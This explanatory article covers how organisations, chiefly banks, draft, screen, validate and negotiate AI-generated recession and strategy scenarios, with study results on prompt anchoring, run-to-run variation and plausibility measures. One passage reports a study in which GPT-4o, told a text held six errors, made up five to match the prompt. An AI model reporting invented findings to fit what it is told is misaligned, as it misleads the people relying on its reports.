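# Human review and negotiation of AI-generated scenarios in organisational decisions

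## What is an AI-generated scenario, and how does it reach a decision?

A scenario is a description of a possible future, in numbers, narrative or both, that an organisation uses to test a decision before committing to it. A bank may use one to test whether it could survive a recession, or a manufacturer to test whether its strategy would still work if a sea route closed. In an AI-generated scenario, a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, has drafted the text or numbers. Drafting takes minutes, so an organisation can easily end up with more scenarios than anyone has time to read. People review a scenario by examining it and then accepting, changing or rejecting it. In negotiation, parties with different knowledge or interests settle what the scenario contains, how harsh it is and how much weight it gets in the decision.

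A scenario describes what could happen, whereas a forecast states what is expected to happen. "The economy will grow by 1.8% next year" is a forecast. "Suppose office rents collapse, two regional lenders fail and the economy shrinks by 2.2%" is a scenario, which a bank can use to work out what it would lose if those things happened. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) makes the same distinction between prediction, which suits systems regular enough to yield one likely outcome, and foresight, which explores a range of outcomes, including unexpected ones.

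An economist can score a growth forecast against actual growth at the end of the year. Reviewers can't judge a scenario this way, because one that never came true may still have been excellent. They rely instead on other qualities, chiefly plausibility (how credible it is that the events could occur together) and severity (how harmful they would be to the organisation or the economy). Increasing the severity can reduce the plausibility. If a recession scenario is made harsher, past some point the committee stops believing in it.

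### Shell and the stress test

According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military began using scenario planning in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into the corporate world in the 1970s. Planners in this tradition write a small set of contrasting futures to shift how managers think, so a scenario succeeds if it provokes a better debate among board members.

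Bank regulators also came to use scenarios, after the financial crisis of 2008. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the legal scholar Judge describes how a regulatory stress test works. The regulator typically supplies the adverse scenario, the bank supplies its data, and the regulator's model calculates how the bank would fare. The test focuses on the bank's capital, the equity it funds itself with, because capital absorbs losses. If too little would remain, the regulator usually makes the bank build up more by forgoing dividends or share repurchases.

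The first of these tests took place in early 2009, during the crisis, so regulators could model the scenario on hardships already under way. They could also be rigorous, because Congress had given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that fell short and could not raise the money from investors. Judge notes that without such a backstop, regulators hesitate to run a public exercise that might expose weak banks. So even in the most technical branch of the field, how tough a test regulators would run depended partly on what they could do about the results.

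### Three kinds of scenario

Numerical economic scenarios, such as the Federal Reserve's for 2026, give figures for variables such as growth, unemployment and interest rates, which a bank can feed into the models that estimate its losses. Narrative scenarios for strategy tell a story about a market, a technology or a region, often with few figures, and managers use the story to debate their plans. Operational loss or accident scenarios describe something going wrong in the organisation's operations, such as a fraud, a cyberattack, a fire or a supplier that stops delivering.

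Researchers have tested language models directly on economic scenarios, while the evidence on narrative scenarios comes from surveys and teaching experience. Documented cases of AI drafting operational scenarios are much harder to find. The closest is in *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, an article from the University of New South Wales business school's BusinessThink. It describes a mid-sized manufacturer that used AI to turn bland "business as usual" stories about its supply chain into a scenario of a year-long geopolitical blockade. The company's executives then invested in local sourcing. This is an anecdote from one of the researchers who promote the method, and it doesn't show whether the executives would have responded the same way to a blockade scenario written by a person.

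### One set of recessions, from brief to decision

A hypothetical mid-sized bank lends mostly against homes and offices. Its managers want to lend another £2 billion against office buildings, and its risk committee wants to know whether the bank could carry those loans through a recession. The early steps in this example resemble a working system that was tested on the G7 economies and described in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025).

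**Brief.** The committee asks in writing for recessions that start next year, include a fall in office values and are severe enough to cause damage. It also chooses a baseline, the expected course of events from which the scenarios will depart. Here the baseline has growth of 1.8%, unemployment of 4.5% and a central bank interest rate of 3.5%.

**Generation.** An analyst turns the brief into a prompt, which is an instruction for a large language model. The model is a machine-learning system, trained on a very large body of text, that writes new text in response to prompts. The analyst's prompt supplies the baseline, asks for a scenario that departs from it and specifies the format of the answer.

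Soleimani asked the model to act as a macro-financial analyst, gave it International Monetary Fund projections and sometimes recent headlines, and requested a severe but coherent scenario for the last quarter of 2027. The model had to fill in fixed fields for growth, inflation, an interest rate, a written rationale and the sectors at risk. The UNSW researchers distinguish three ways of prompting a model: requesting finished scenarios all at once, requesting them in steps (trends, then uncertainties, then scenarios), and also having the model criticise and revise its own draft.

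The bank's analyst asks for forty recessions. In one of them office tenants leave, regional lenders fail and credit dries up; growth comes out at −2.2%, unemployment at 8.0% and the interest rate at 1.5%. What the bank needs from these figures is the shock, the difference between the scenario's value and the baseline value:

- growth: −2.2 − 1.8 = −4.0 percentage points
- unemployment: 8.0 − 4.5 = +3.5 points
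- interest rate: 1.5 − 3.5 = −2.0 points

Soleimani singles out the subtraction as a source of error, even though it looks simple. Someone who reads an interest rate of 3.6% as a rise of 3.6 points mistakes a rate that barely moved for a sharp tightening, and so thinks the scenario is far more severe than it is.

**Screening.** Before anyone reads the forty drafts, a program checks them against screening rules and rejects six. Three lack a required figure, two give changes that do not match the levels they report, and one has unemployment falling while the economy shrinks by 5%. How many scenarios are rejected depends heavily on the model. Soleimani requested 840 scenarios from each of two models; 838 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna passed the checks on format and coherence, compared with 744 from Meta's older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Passing shows only that a scenario contains the required figures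 and that they do not contradict each other in ways the programmer anticipated.

**Analyst review.** The analyst finds that twenty-nine of the thirty-four drafts repeat the other five under different titles, and keeps only those five. In the office scenario, half the tenants leave but office values fall by only 10%. That makes no sense to someone who knows the market, so the analyst changes the fall to 30%. This change is an override, meaning a human decision to depart from the model's output.

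The UNSW researchers would call part of this work testing, which means checking whether the scenarios cover the main uncertainties and make sense for the organisation. They would call another part tuning, which means adjusting the time horizon, complexity or tone. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A tired reader who has reached the thirtieth fluent, well-formatted recession scenario may well accept the 10% without questioning it.

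**Validation.** Validation is the gathering of evidence that a scenario, or the system that produced it, is fit for a stated use. The independent validator, who did not write the prompt and does not report to the person who did, reruns it, reads the six rejected drafts and notices that the central bank cuts interest rates in all five surviving recessions. The validator asks what would happen if inflation stayed high and the bank could not cut rates. The analyst has no good answer, rewrites the prompt and brings back a sixth scenario with inflation at 5% and rising rates. Bank supervisors' guidance on models calls this kind of criticism "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to have a model or its output changed. Of these, standing is the easiest for organisations to neglect. If the analyst had been free to ignore the question,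 the committee would have seen only the five recessions in which the central bank cuts rates.

**Negotiation.** The risk committee receives six scenarios. The head of property lending, who has £2 billion at stake, calls a 30% fall in office values absurd and proposes 15%. The chief risk officer wants 40%. The finance director mostly wants fewer scenarios, because each one takes staff a week to calculate. They agree on a 25% fall and three scenarios, with the most weight on the high-inflation one. The 25% figure is a compromise between people with different knowledge and aims, but a reader of the final document could easily mistake it for the model's output.

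**Approval.** The committee approves the three scenarios, and its minutes record what changed since the model's draft, who asked for each change and why. From then on, the committee is responsible for the scenarios, even though a model drafted them.

**Use.** The bank's loss models estimate its losses under each of the three scenarios. In the worst one, with the new office loans included, capital falls from 13.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets to 10.4%. The loss model is based on data from years when offices were full, so the risk staff add an overlay, a documented human adjustment to a model's numerical result, which lowers the figure to 10.1%. Both figures are below the bank's own floor of 10.5%, so the committee cuts the new lending to £1 billion.

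An outside supervisor is also involved. The supervisor took no part in the bargaining but can read the minutes, ask where the 25% came from and run separate tests. Judge points out that the stress tests banks run with their own tools also help supervisors assess how well a bank manages risk, separately from whether it would survive.

Most organisations outside banking have no loss model to run a scenario through, so the last step is less formal. The UNSW researchers propose a scoring scheme. Managers rate each scenario from one to five on probability, effect on the current business, urgency and disruption to strategy, and add up the ratings. They then consider how much risk the organisation can bear and how much it is willing to take, and choose one of five responses, ranging from immediate action through contingency plans to ignoring the scenario. Two firms may therefore respond differently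 to a scenario they score alike. The researchers developed their approach over seven deliveries of an executive MBA course and more than a dozen consulting sessions. This experience shows that managers can use the approach but does not establish that it improves their decisions.

A scenario can also go through every step and change nothing. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and co-authors of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most companies gave little detail on how they had built their scenarios or how the results informed strategy, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. AI had no particular role in these scenarios, but making scenarios easier to draft would not solve the problem and could make it worse.

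Soleimani recommends the arrangement in the invented case, where a risk committee screens and edits a menu of model-generated scenarios and adds some of them to the institution's library. Soleimani's experiment measured models and simulated portfolios but did not test the menu with a committee.

### How common the practice is in 2026

AI is common in the organisations that use scenarios. Its use for writing them is patchier, and the available figures are rough.

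The best figures on AI use in strategy work come from the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a joint survey with the OECD of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, conducted in mid-2025. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users applied it to scenario development, or roughly four in ten of all respondents. The respondents belonged to professional foresight networks, so the share is probably lower in ordinary planning departments. Most kept AI to simpler research tasks such as scanning and summarising, where it sped up their work by about 10 to 15%. Very few had built it into the whole process.

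The share is smaller among financial authorities. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed regulators and central banks between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the 103 that answered the question on scenario generation and forecasting, 5% had fully deployed AI for this purpose, 10% were piloting or developing it, and another 8% expected to deploy it within three years. The category also includes forecasts and older kinds of machine learning, so at most 15% (the first two groups combined) were using language models to write scenarios. Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management* similarly reports that 39.6% of 48 central banks used no AI in their risk departments in 2026, and the rest used it mostly for research, drafting documents or transcription.

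No comparable number exists for commercial banks. The Cambridge researchers asked firms about 28 uses of AI, but not about scenario writing. The closest use on the list may be environmental and climate risk, where scenario analysis is a standard tool. It ranked last, with 9.1% of firms piloting AI and 3.4% fully deploying it.

General adoption figures are far higher. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in October 2026, 86% of 196 UK financial firms reported using AI, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), but this figure covers AI used for any purpose. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that most of the AI agents these firms had deployed recommended actions and left the decision to people, and that only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy.

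## How much of an AI-generated scenario comes from the model, and how much from the prompt?

An analyst who asks a language model for a severe recession scenario gets back figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, with a paragraph explaining them. Soleimani tested whether the model works out the figures from the events in that paragraph, as a reader might naturally assume. In the October 2026 version of the study, which uses model runs from that August, the growth figure came largely from the prompt.

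Soleimani studied AI-generated scenarios directly. Most of the other relevant studies tested forecasts, ratings or proofreading, so their results are less certain to apply to scenarios.

### Thirty prompts and seven countries

Soleimani wrote thirty prompts by hand, each built around one story, such as a cyberattack, a trade disruption or a crash in commodity prices. Every prompt gave a range for how far growth should fall below the baseline. Eight prompts described trouble that stayed contained, seventeen a severe downturn and five a systemic crisis. The ranges for these three tiers overlapped and were 2, 4 and 5 percentage points wide, and the model was instructed not to settle on the middle of the range.

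The model answered 30 prompts for each of the seven G7 countries under four settings, with or without retrieved country data (economic profiles that a program looks up and adds to the prompt) and with or without recent news headlines. This makes 840 intended scenarios per run.

Soleimani ran GPT-5.6-luna twice with identical settings and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once. In a further run, Soleimani gave GPT the thirty stories without the ranges, which shows what the model does when nobody tells it how bad things should be.

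The last stage turned the scenarios into losses on two simulated portfolios, and the headline numbers should be read with caution. Soleimani assumed that each point of lost growth lowers share prices by 3.5% over a quarter. An attempt to estimate this effect from 43 quarters of American data gave a result with the wrong sign, so Soleimani kept the assumption. Under that assumption, the loss that a portfolio of shares, Treasury bonds and gold should exceed in only one quarter in twenty was 3.9 times its historical value. Against a different statistical benchmark, the same loss was 2.4 times normal. A reviewer who reads that a scenario "quadruples losses" needs to know who set the conversion from growth to share prices, and what counts as normal.

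### What the screening rules let through

The screening rules rejected any scenario in which the economy grew or shrank by more than 10%, inflation passed 20%, or the interest rate left the range from −1% to 15%. They also rejected a deep recession in which inflation fell while the central bank raised rates, unless the text gave a credible reason. Growth had to be at least half a percentage point below the baseline. Scenarios that met these rules then got a score from 0 to 5 for the substance of the explanation and the coherence of the figures, and needed 2.5 to pass.

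Only 0.2% of GPT's scenarios failed, and none did once Soleimani removed the ranges from the prompts.

The low rejection rate is very weak evidence of realism, because the limits are so wide that a Canadian scenario with the economy shrinking by 7%, inflation at 18% and an interest rate of 14% would stay within all of them. Either excellent scenarios or loose rules could produce a low rejection rate. Soleimani accepts this and calls the surviving scenarios "schema-valid and internally consistent" instead of plausible, because no economist had judged them.

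The rules did affect Llama, which lost 11.4% of its scenarios. Its mildest surviving scenario had growth 0.503 points below the baseline, just past the required half point. So the rule removed Llama's mildest scenarios, which left the remaining ones harsher on average than the full set it generated.

A reviewer who hears that 99.8% of scenarios passed should ask to see the rules and check whether they would exclude an absurd scenario. If the rules exclude many drafts, those drafts are worth reading too, because they show which kinds of scenario the committee will never see.

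### Severity followed the prompt

GPT's growth shocks were close to the middle of the ranges in the prompts, despite the instruction to avoid the middle. The average shock for each tier was within 0.2 percentage points of the midpoint. The table gives each average in percentage points, with the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) in brackets.

| Severity tier | Width of the prompted range | GPT-5.6-luna | Llama-3.1-8B |
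|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 2 | −1.98 (0.25) | −2.84 (1.76) |
| Severe | 4 | −3.99 (0.49) | −3.96 (1.99) |
| Systemic | 5 | −6.32 (0.58) | −5.43 (2.91) |

Researchers call this pull towards a supplied number "anchoring". GPT's figures covered only a small part of the 4-point range available in the severe tier, regardless of the country or story. Llama's figures were four to seven times more spread out.

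Once the country and the other settings are accounted for, the choice of prompt explains 95% of the remaining variation in GPT's growth shocks, compared with 41% for Llama. Soleimani rightly warns against reading too much into the 95%. The prompts specified the severity, so the output was almost certain to reflect it.

The run without ranges is better evidence. GPT wrote mild recessions that resembled each other, with the average shortfall in growth shrinking from 3.85 points to 2.20 and the standard deviation from 1.48 to 0.63. It still labelled 95% of them "severe" and none "contained", although 2.20 points is close to the average it had given for contained trouble when it had a range to follow. A committee can therefore learn almost nothing about the size of the shock from the label.

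Headlines also had a detectable effect on GPT's simulated losses only in this run, and the effect was small. Adding today's news to a prompt that already specifies the severity may change little beyond the wording. Retrieved country data had no detectable effect on losses in any run, though Soleimani's country profiles differed mainly in three numbers and so gave the model little country-specific information.

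The most severe scenarios also depended on the prompt. When Soleimani ranked GPT's scenarios by their simulated losses on the main portfolio, the ten with the largest losses all came from one prompt, about a currency and funding crisis spreading from emerging markets. Because they covered five countries and most of the retrieval and news settings, a committee could easily mistake them for ten separate warnings.

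A scenario can still be useful when the prompt sets the range of severity. Bank regulators also prescribe severity in their stress tests. But a reviewer should ask whoever chose the range why they chose it. It also helps to rerun the prompt without the range to see how much the resulting figure changes, and to trace the worst scenarios back to their prompts before counting them as independent.

### Would another model do the same?

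The prompt's influence may vary by model. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the mistakes in short English passages. Some prompts overstated the number of mistakes by two, and others understated it by two. Moving from the low number to the high one, a difference of four, raised the number of mistakes reported by the GPT and Claude models by 3.3 to 3.7, but raised the number reported by two Gemini models by only about 0.2 or less.

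In one of Yang's cases, a passage contained four mistakes, and GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt didn't say how many there were. When the prompt said there were six, it repeated that one and made up five more. Yang could detect the invented mistakes because the passages came with an answer key. A hypothetical recession has no answer key, so a reviewer could not easily tell whether a model had reasoned its way to a 6-point fall in growth or had written a story to fit that figure.

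Yang is cautious about the cause, because a model that repeats a number given in the prompt may simply be following instructions. The Gemini models also found too few mistakes with every prompt, so the number's lack of effect on them may not be a strength.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an anchoring test on language models in 2,430 versions, changing the model family, the instructions, the distance of the anchor and other details. Depending on the version, the models anchored strongly, not at all, or in the opposite direction. Soleimani's finding therefore can't be assumed to hold beyond GPT-5.6-luna and these prompts, so a bank that uses another model has to test that model.

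A model's confidence may explain some of the differences. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models resist an anchor when they are confident and give way when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. If this carries over to scenarios, it would be unwise to rely on a model to resist an anchor on severity, because a question such as how deep a hypothetical recession should be has no correct answer for the model to be confident about.

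### Why the milder recession can look worse

In Soleimani's main run, growth averaged −2.00% in the American scenarios and −3.01% in the Italian ones. Although Italy's recession is deeper, the United States ranks first in a table of shocks because the International Monetary Fund had expected faster growth there.

| | Growth in the scenario | Baseline growth | Shock (scenario minus baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
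| United States | −2.00% | 2.10% | −4.10 points |
| Italy | −3.01% | 0.50% | −3.51 points |

Soleimani argues that the ranking in the last column is mostly arithmetic, because the model generates a recession of similar depth for every country and subtracting a larger baseline gives a larger shock. Baseline growth explains 84% of the variation in GPT's average shocks across the seven countries. A committee that saw only the last column might instead conclude that the model rates the American economy as more fragile.

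The argument that a model produces the same recession everywhere fits Llama better than GPT. If a model's growth rate were the same for every country, each extra point of baseline growth would add one point to the shock. For Llama it added 1.15 points, which is close to one given the uncertainty with only seven countries. For GPT it added 0.35. GPT's shocks varied less across countries than its growth rates did, so its scenarios don't quite describe the same recession everywhere.

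Soleimani's practical point still holds, because differences that track the baseline so closely are poor evidence that a model has weighed each country's weaknesses. A second test on Llama supports the point. It used the changes stated in the model's output instead of calculating them by subtraction, and the country then explained about 1% of the variation in losses, down from 9%, which was too small an effect to distinguish from chance.

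Reviewers should ask for all three columns. Which one matters depends on the use, since some loss models take growth rates as input and others take departures from the baseline. If someone claims that the model's output shows one country is more vulnerable than another, reviewers should first check whether the ranking just follows the baselines.

### When the story and the numbers disagree

A bank's risk committee reads and debates the scenario's story, while the bank's loss models use its numbers. Reviewing the story gives assurance about the numbers only if the numbers change when the story does.

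Soleimani tested this with a separate language classifier that used only the written explanation to score how severe it sounded, from 0 for normal conditions to 1 for a crisis. If growth always fell in proportion to the severity of the text, the correlation would be −1. It was −0.12 and −0.11 in the two GPT runs, −0.06 for Llama, and practically zero for GPT without the ranges. In GPT's main run, moving from the mildest-sounding text to the most alarming was associated with a further loss of only about 0.8 points of growth.

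In one of the Canadian scenarios, American corporate debt and technology shares fall sharply, funding for banks tightens, and housing wealth and commodity prices drop. Growth is −3.8% against a baseline of 1.9%, a shock of −5.7 points. GPT labelled the scenario systemic, the highest tier. The classifier rated "stress" a better description of the text than "crisis" and scored it 0.68, even though the text states the growth figure. The scenario also received the maximum plausibility score under the screening rules.

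The evidence for a weak link is limited. Nobody has compared the classifier's scores with those of economists, and if the scores are noisy, the correlation will look weaker than it is. GPT's figures also vary little within each tier, which is part of the reason the correlations there are low. When Soleimani corrected for this, the contained tier showed a strong link in the first run (−0.85) and a somewhat weaker one in the repeat (−0.65). In the severe and systemic tiers, which matter most for a stress test and make up nearly three quarters of the scenarios, the corrected correlations stayed small, with some positive and some negative.

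Human experts have a similar problem. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, point out that in conventional energy scenarios, turning a storyline into model inputs depends heavily on the modeller's interpretation, which can leave the numbers only loosely connected to the narrative. They propose splitting the work into stages. One language model plays a panel of five experts and scores how strongly each factor, such as public acceptance or carbon pricing, helps or hinders the others. An algorithm uses the scores to build internally consistent pathways, and another simulated panel adds numbers to a pathway only after it has been selected. Soleimani proposes a similar approach as a next experiment, which would establish the mechanism first and derive the size of the shock from it. Ross and Ross applied their method to Germany's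 energy transition only as a proof of concept, so it is still unclear whether it connects numbers to the narrative more closely than a single prompt does.

A reviewer can do a quick check without these methods by reading the story with the figures covered, writing down how far growth should fall, and then comparing that estimate with the scenario's figure. A large gap means that the story or the number needs work.

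Llama made a more basic error. Soleimani asked each model to give both the new level of each variable and its change from the baseline. GPT's two figures agreed in every scenario, but Llama's disagreed by more than half a point on at least one variable in 89.5% of the scenarios that had passed screening. The median discrepancy was 1.7 points, and nothing in the prose revealed the problem. Software can recompute the subtraction for every scenario in seconds. Reviewers should insist on seeing the result before reading anything else, because a scenario that is inconsistent with the baseline does not answer the question.

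### Running the same prompt twice

Soleimani's two GPT runs used the same prompts, data, headlines and settings. Of the 836 scenarios that passed screening in both, only 53.9% had the same growth shock the second time. The shares were similar for inflation (52.9%), interest rates (57.8%) and the scenario's title (57.2%). Most differences were small, averaging under 0.2 points, but the largest were 1.3 points for growth, 2.6 for inflation and 3.8 for the interest rate. An interest rate difference that large can turn a scenario in which the central bank helps borrowers into one in which it makes borrowing more expensive.

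The averages barely differed between the two runs. Mean growth was −2.635% in one and −2.642% in the other, and the simulated losses, pooled over both portfolios, were 4.058 and 4.064 times their historical value.

Two runs suggest that the average of several hundred scenarios will come out much the same each time, but an organisation cannot rely on any single scenario to do so. Committees usually adopt single scenarios. If the minutes record only that the bank used "the AI's financial contagion scenario", nobody may be able to generate it again, so the bank has to save the scenario itself, along with the prompt and the data behind it. Before a committee adopts a scenario, the analyst should also run its prompt ten or twenty times and show members the spread, so they can see whether the scenario is typical.

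Scenarios vary between runs partly for technical reasons. GPT-5.6-luna does not let users switch off the randomness in how it picks words. Soleimani also found that asking a news service for the same dates a few hours later returned different headlines, which changes the prompt without anyone editing it. Moving one step of the data preparation to a different kind of processor could also change the prompt. Anyone comparing two models, or this quarter's scenarios with last quarter's, should confirm that the inputs were identical.

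### What the model does contribute

Because the prompt largely settled the growth figure, Soleimani looks for the model's contribution in the account of how a shock spreads, the list of sectors at risk, and the way inflation and interest rates respond. The sectors were the steadiest part. Both GPT runs produced the same ten most frequent labels in almost the same order, led by banks, commercial property and construction. Their accuracy is unknown because Soleimani had nothing to score them against. The prompts gave no range for inflation, but the choice of prompt still explained 92% of the remaining variation in GPT's figures, so the story Soleimani had written largely determined them.

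Asking a model to play different experts may add little variety to its scenarios, although the closest test concerned forecasts. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 invented biographies of people with economic expertise and had it answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as each person. The AI forecasts were about as accurate as the human ones, but they hardly differed from each other. For inflation in the following year, the typical standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points among the AI forecasts and 0.24 among the human ones. Leaving out the biographies made no measurable difference to accuracy.

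This fits with Soleimani's results because the prompts were changed in different ways. GPT's numbers moved a great deal when the prompt contained new stories and ranges, but GPT-4o's hardly moved when new biographies were added to the same economic data. The small effect of biographies also raises a doubt about Ross and Ross's panel, in which one model plays all five experts. A reviewer who receives scenarios from "five different perspectives" should check whether the numbers differ as well as the wording.

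Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, found a loosely related pattern at the International Monetary Fund. When GPT models rated how well the Fund's country reports covered financial risks, their marks were higher and less spread out than those of human economists. Rating a report is a very different task from generating a recession scenario, but the models' answers were again rosier and less varied, much as GPT's were when Soleimani removed the ranges.

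It is unclear how far these findings apply to the best models. Soleimani tested two compact models, with GPT's reasoning mode switched off, so neither reasoned at length about the economics before answering. A stronger model with time to reason might derive a shock from its own story, or follow the range in the prompt even more closely. The study also covers only English-language sources and a single future date.

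The larger gap is that no person rated the scenarios for realism. GPT's recessions were deeper with the ranges than without them, but the study doesn't show which set an experienced economist would find more believable.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) reports human ratings for another kind of AI-written scenario. Researchers generated 8,356 short scenarios about what could go wrong when AI agents take over tasks at work, and had workers rate 450 of them, each in their own occupation. The workers gave an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, which is encouraging for narrative scenarios, though these contained no economic figures. A language model that rated the full set gave a higher average for plausibility, 4.81, but a lower one for originality, 1.80 against the workers' 2.96. A team that has a model score its scenarios should therefore have people score a sample too,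 and compare the two sets of scores before relying on the model for the rest.

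## How can a scenario be validated when it is not a forecast?

Reviewers can't score a hypothetical recession against later events the way they score a forecast. Even if the recession happens, whoever wrote the scenario may just have been lucky.

Attaching a probability to the scenario hardly helps to validate it. Suppose a bank gives its recession scenario a one-in-twenty chance of happening in any year. The chance of ten years without such a recession is about 60% if the bank is right, and about 90% if the true annual chance is one in a hundred. Ten quiet years are therefore weak evidence about which figure is correct, and the committee has to decide on its loans now.

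Organisations can still test some parts of a scenario exercise against outcomes. The baseline is a forecast, so economists can score it. A loss model links unemployment to defaults, and the bank can compare that link with past downturns. Researchers can also build a set of scenarios from what people knew at an earlier date and check whether the set contains what happened next.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) compared generated scenarios with later events, using a program that searches for possible chains of events by logic, without a language model. The program started from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, allowed up to five events, and returned eight narratives. Together, these put five of the fifteen pairs of countries at war. Three wars had broken out among these countries by the start of 2026, and each is the ending of one of the narratives. In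 a second exercise, on shipping routes, the Suez set included the blockage of the canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but it missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

This is encouraging, but the researchers published in 2026, so they knew about the wars when they designed the exercise. Hindsight is hard to keep out of choices such as which countries to include and which events to allow. The program can also only produce events that someone put on its list.

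### Six substitute tests

Since outcomes settle so little, reviewers rely on other tests. A bad scenario can pass any one of them.

| Test | What the reviewer asks | How a poor scenario can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could these events occur together? | It copies the last recession |
| Severity | Would it do real harm? | It is harsh, but not where this organisation is weak |
| Internal consistency | Do any of the parts contradict each other? | The contradiction involves something the scenario leaves out |
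| Coverage | Does the set include different kinds of trouble? | The titles differ but the figures all move the same way |
| Relevance | Does it bear on this decision? | It covers only what managers already worry about |
| Traceability | Can an outsider see where each assumption came from? | The sources exist but do not support the figure |

Apart from one study of energy pathways, the evidence in this section concerns scenarios not written by a language model. The tests also apply to AI-generated scenarios, because they check a scenario's events and figures regardless of who or what wrote it. Screening rules such as Soleimani's automate only the crudest part of the consistency test.

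Traceability is the hardest test to apply to a language model's draft. Ross and Ross saved the full discussions of their simulated expert panels, which run to more than 250,000 words. An auditor with a specific question can look up the answer there, but a committee member would need about 17 hours to read it all. A model's written rationale is even weaker evidence of where a number came from, since the stories and growth figures in Soleimani's experiment were only loosely connected. A reviewer should ask for evidence from outside the model, such as the fall in office values in an earlier crisis.

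The tests also conflict, most seriously over plausibility and surprise. Planners want a scenario to challenge what managers expect, but people find the future they expect easiest to believe. Shell's planners had worked through a disruption of oil supplies before the embargo of October 1973, when the standard projection was that existing trends would continue. A committee that kept only the most believable futures could easily have dropped that scenario.

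Validation is difficult partly because people use "plausible" in two senses. Abdelwahed and colleagues follow the strategy tradition, in which a scenario is plausible if it can happen, however unlikely, and planners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. Their program therefore never ranks narratives by likelihood, and it discards any in which all the main uncertainties end the way people conventionally expect. Bank supervisors usually mean something closer to likelihood. A strategist can defend a strange scenario by explaining how it could happen, but a bank's validator will also want to know how far it is from anything in the data.

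### Plausibility as a distance

The Mahalanobis distance is the standard measure of how unusual a scenario's combination of values is, given how the variables normally move together.

A bank might be concerned with two variables, the shortfall in growth and the rise in interest rates, both measured in percentage points from the baseline. Their standard deviations are 2 and 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so bigger shortfalls have tended to come with bigger rate rises. The bank's committee is considering two scenarios, both with a growth shortfall of 4. Rates rise by 1 point in the first, written (4, +1), and fall by 1 point in the second, written (4, −1).

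Looked at one variable at a time, the scenarios are equally extreme, with growth two standard deviations from the baseline and the interest rate one. The Mahalanobis distance separates them. In general, its square is xᵀΣ⁻¹x, where x lists the departures from the baseline and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and the covariance. Here the variances are 4 and 1 and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. For a shortfall g and a rate rise r, the formula becomes:

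d² = (g² − 2gr + 4r²) / 3

- (4, +1): d² = (16 − 8 + 4) / 3 = 4, so the distance is 2
- (4, −1): d² = (16 + 8 + 4) / 3 = 9.33, so the distance is 3.06

The scenario with the rate cut is further from the baseline because it goes against the past pattern. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) describes how to turn this distance into a probability. If the two variables follow a normal distribution, about 86% of outcomes lie closer to the baseline than (4, +1), and about 99% lie closer than (4, −1). The distance can also be used with distributions that have more extreme events, such as Student's t, but the percentages change.

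Suppose the bank's loss is 3 times the growth shortfall plus 2 times the rate rise. The loss is 14 under (4, +1) and 10 under (4, −1). The scenario (4, −1) is the worse stress test because it is less plausible and causes a smaller loss.

### Searching for the worst case

A bank can search for a severe enough scenario instead of waiting for someone to propose one. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) defines a region of plausible scenarios and searches it for the one with the largest loss.

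The bank's loss formula is simple enough that the worst loss can be calculated by hand. The variance of the loss is 3² × 4 + 2² × 1 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 52, so its standard deviation is 7.21. The worst loss within distance 2 is twice that, about 14.4, and occurs near (3.9, +1.4). The analyst's guess of (4, +1) was close. Guessing is much harder when a scenario has thirty variables and losses don't rise in a straight line.

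About 11.6 of the 14.4 comes from the growth shortfall, which suggests that cutting loans that depend on growth would help more than protecting against higher rates. Breuer and colleagues say a stress scenario should be plausible and severe, and should also suggest ways to reduce risk.

They also address a common shortcut, in which a committee specifies one variable and leaves the others at their baseline values. In the example, a 4-point shortfall with unchanged rates lies at distance 2.31 and gives a loss of 12. If the analyst instead raises the rate by 1 point, the rise expected from the data after such a shortfall, the distance falls to 2 and the loss rises to 14. Leaving the rate unchanged therefore makes the scenario both less plausible and milder here.

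Defining "plausible" by a percentage of outcomes can also inflate the worst loss when irrelevant variables are added. Suppose the bank uses the region around the baseline that contains 86% of outcomes, then adds eight variables that have no effect on its losses. To contain the same share of outcomes in ten dimensions, the region has to extend to a distance of about 3.9 instead of 2, and the worst loss almost doubles to 28 even though nothing about the bank has changed. Fixing the distance instead of the percentage avoids the problem.

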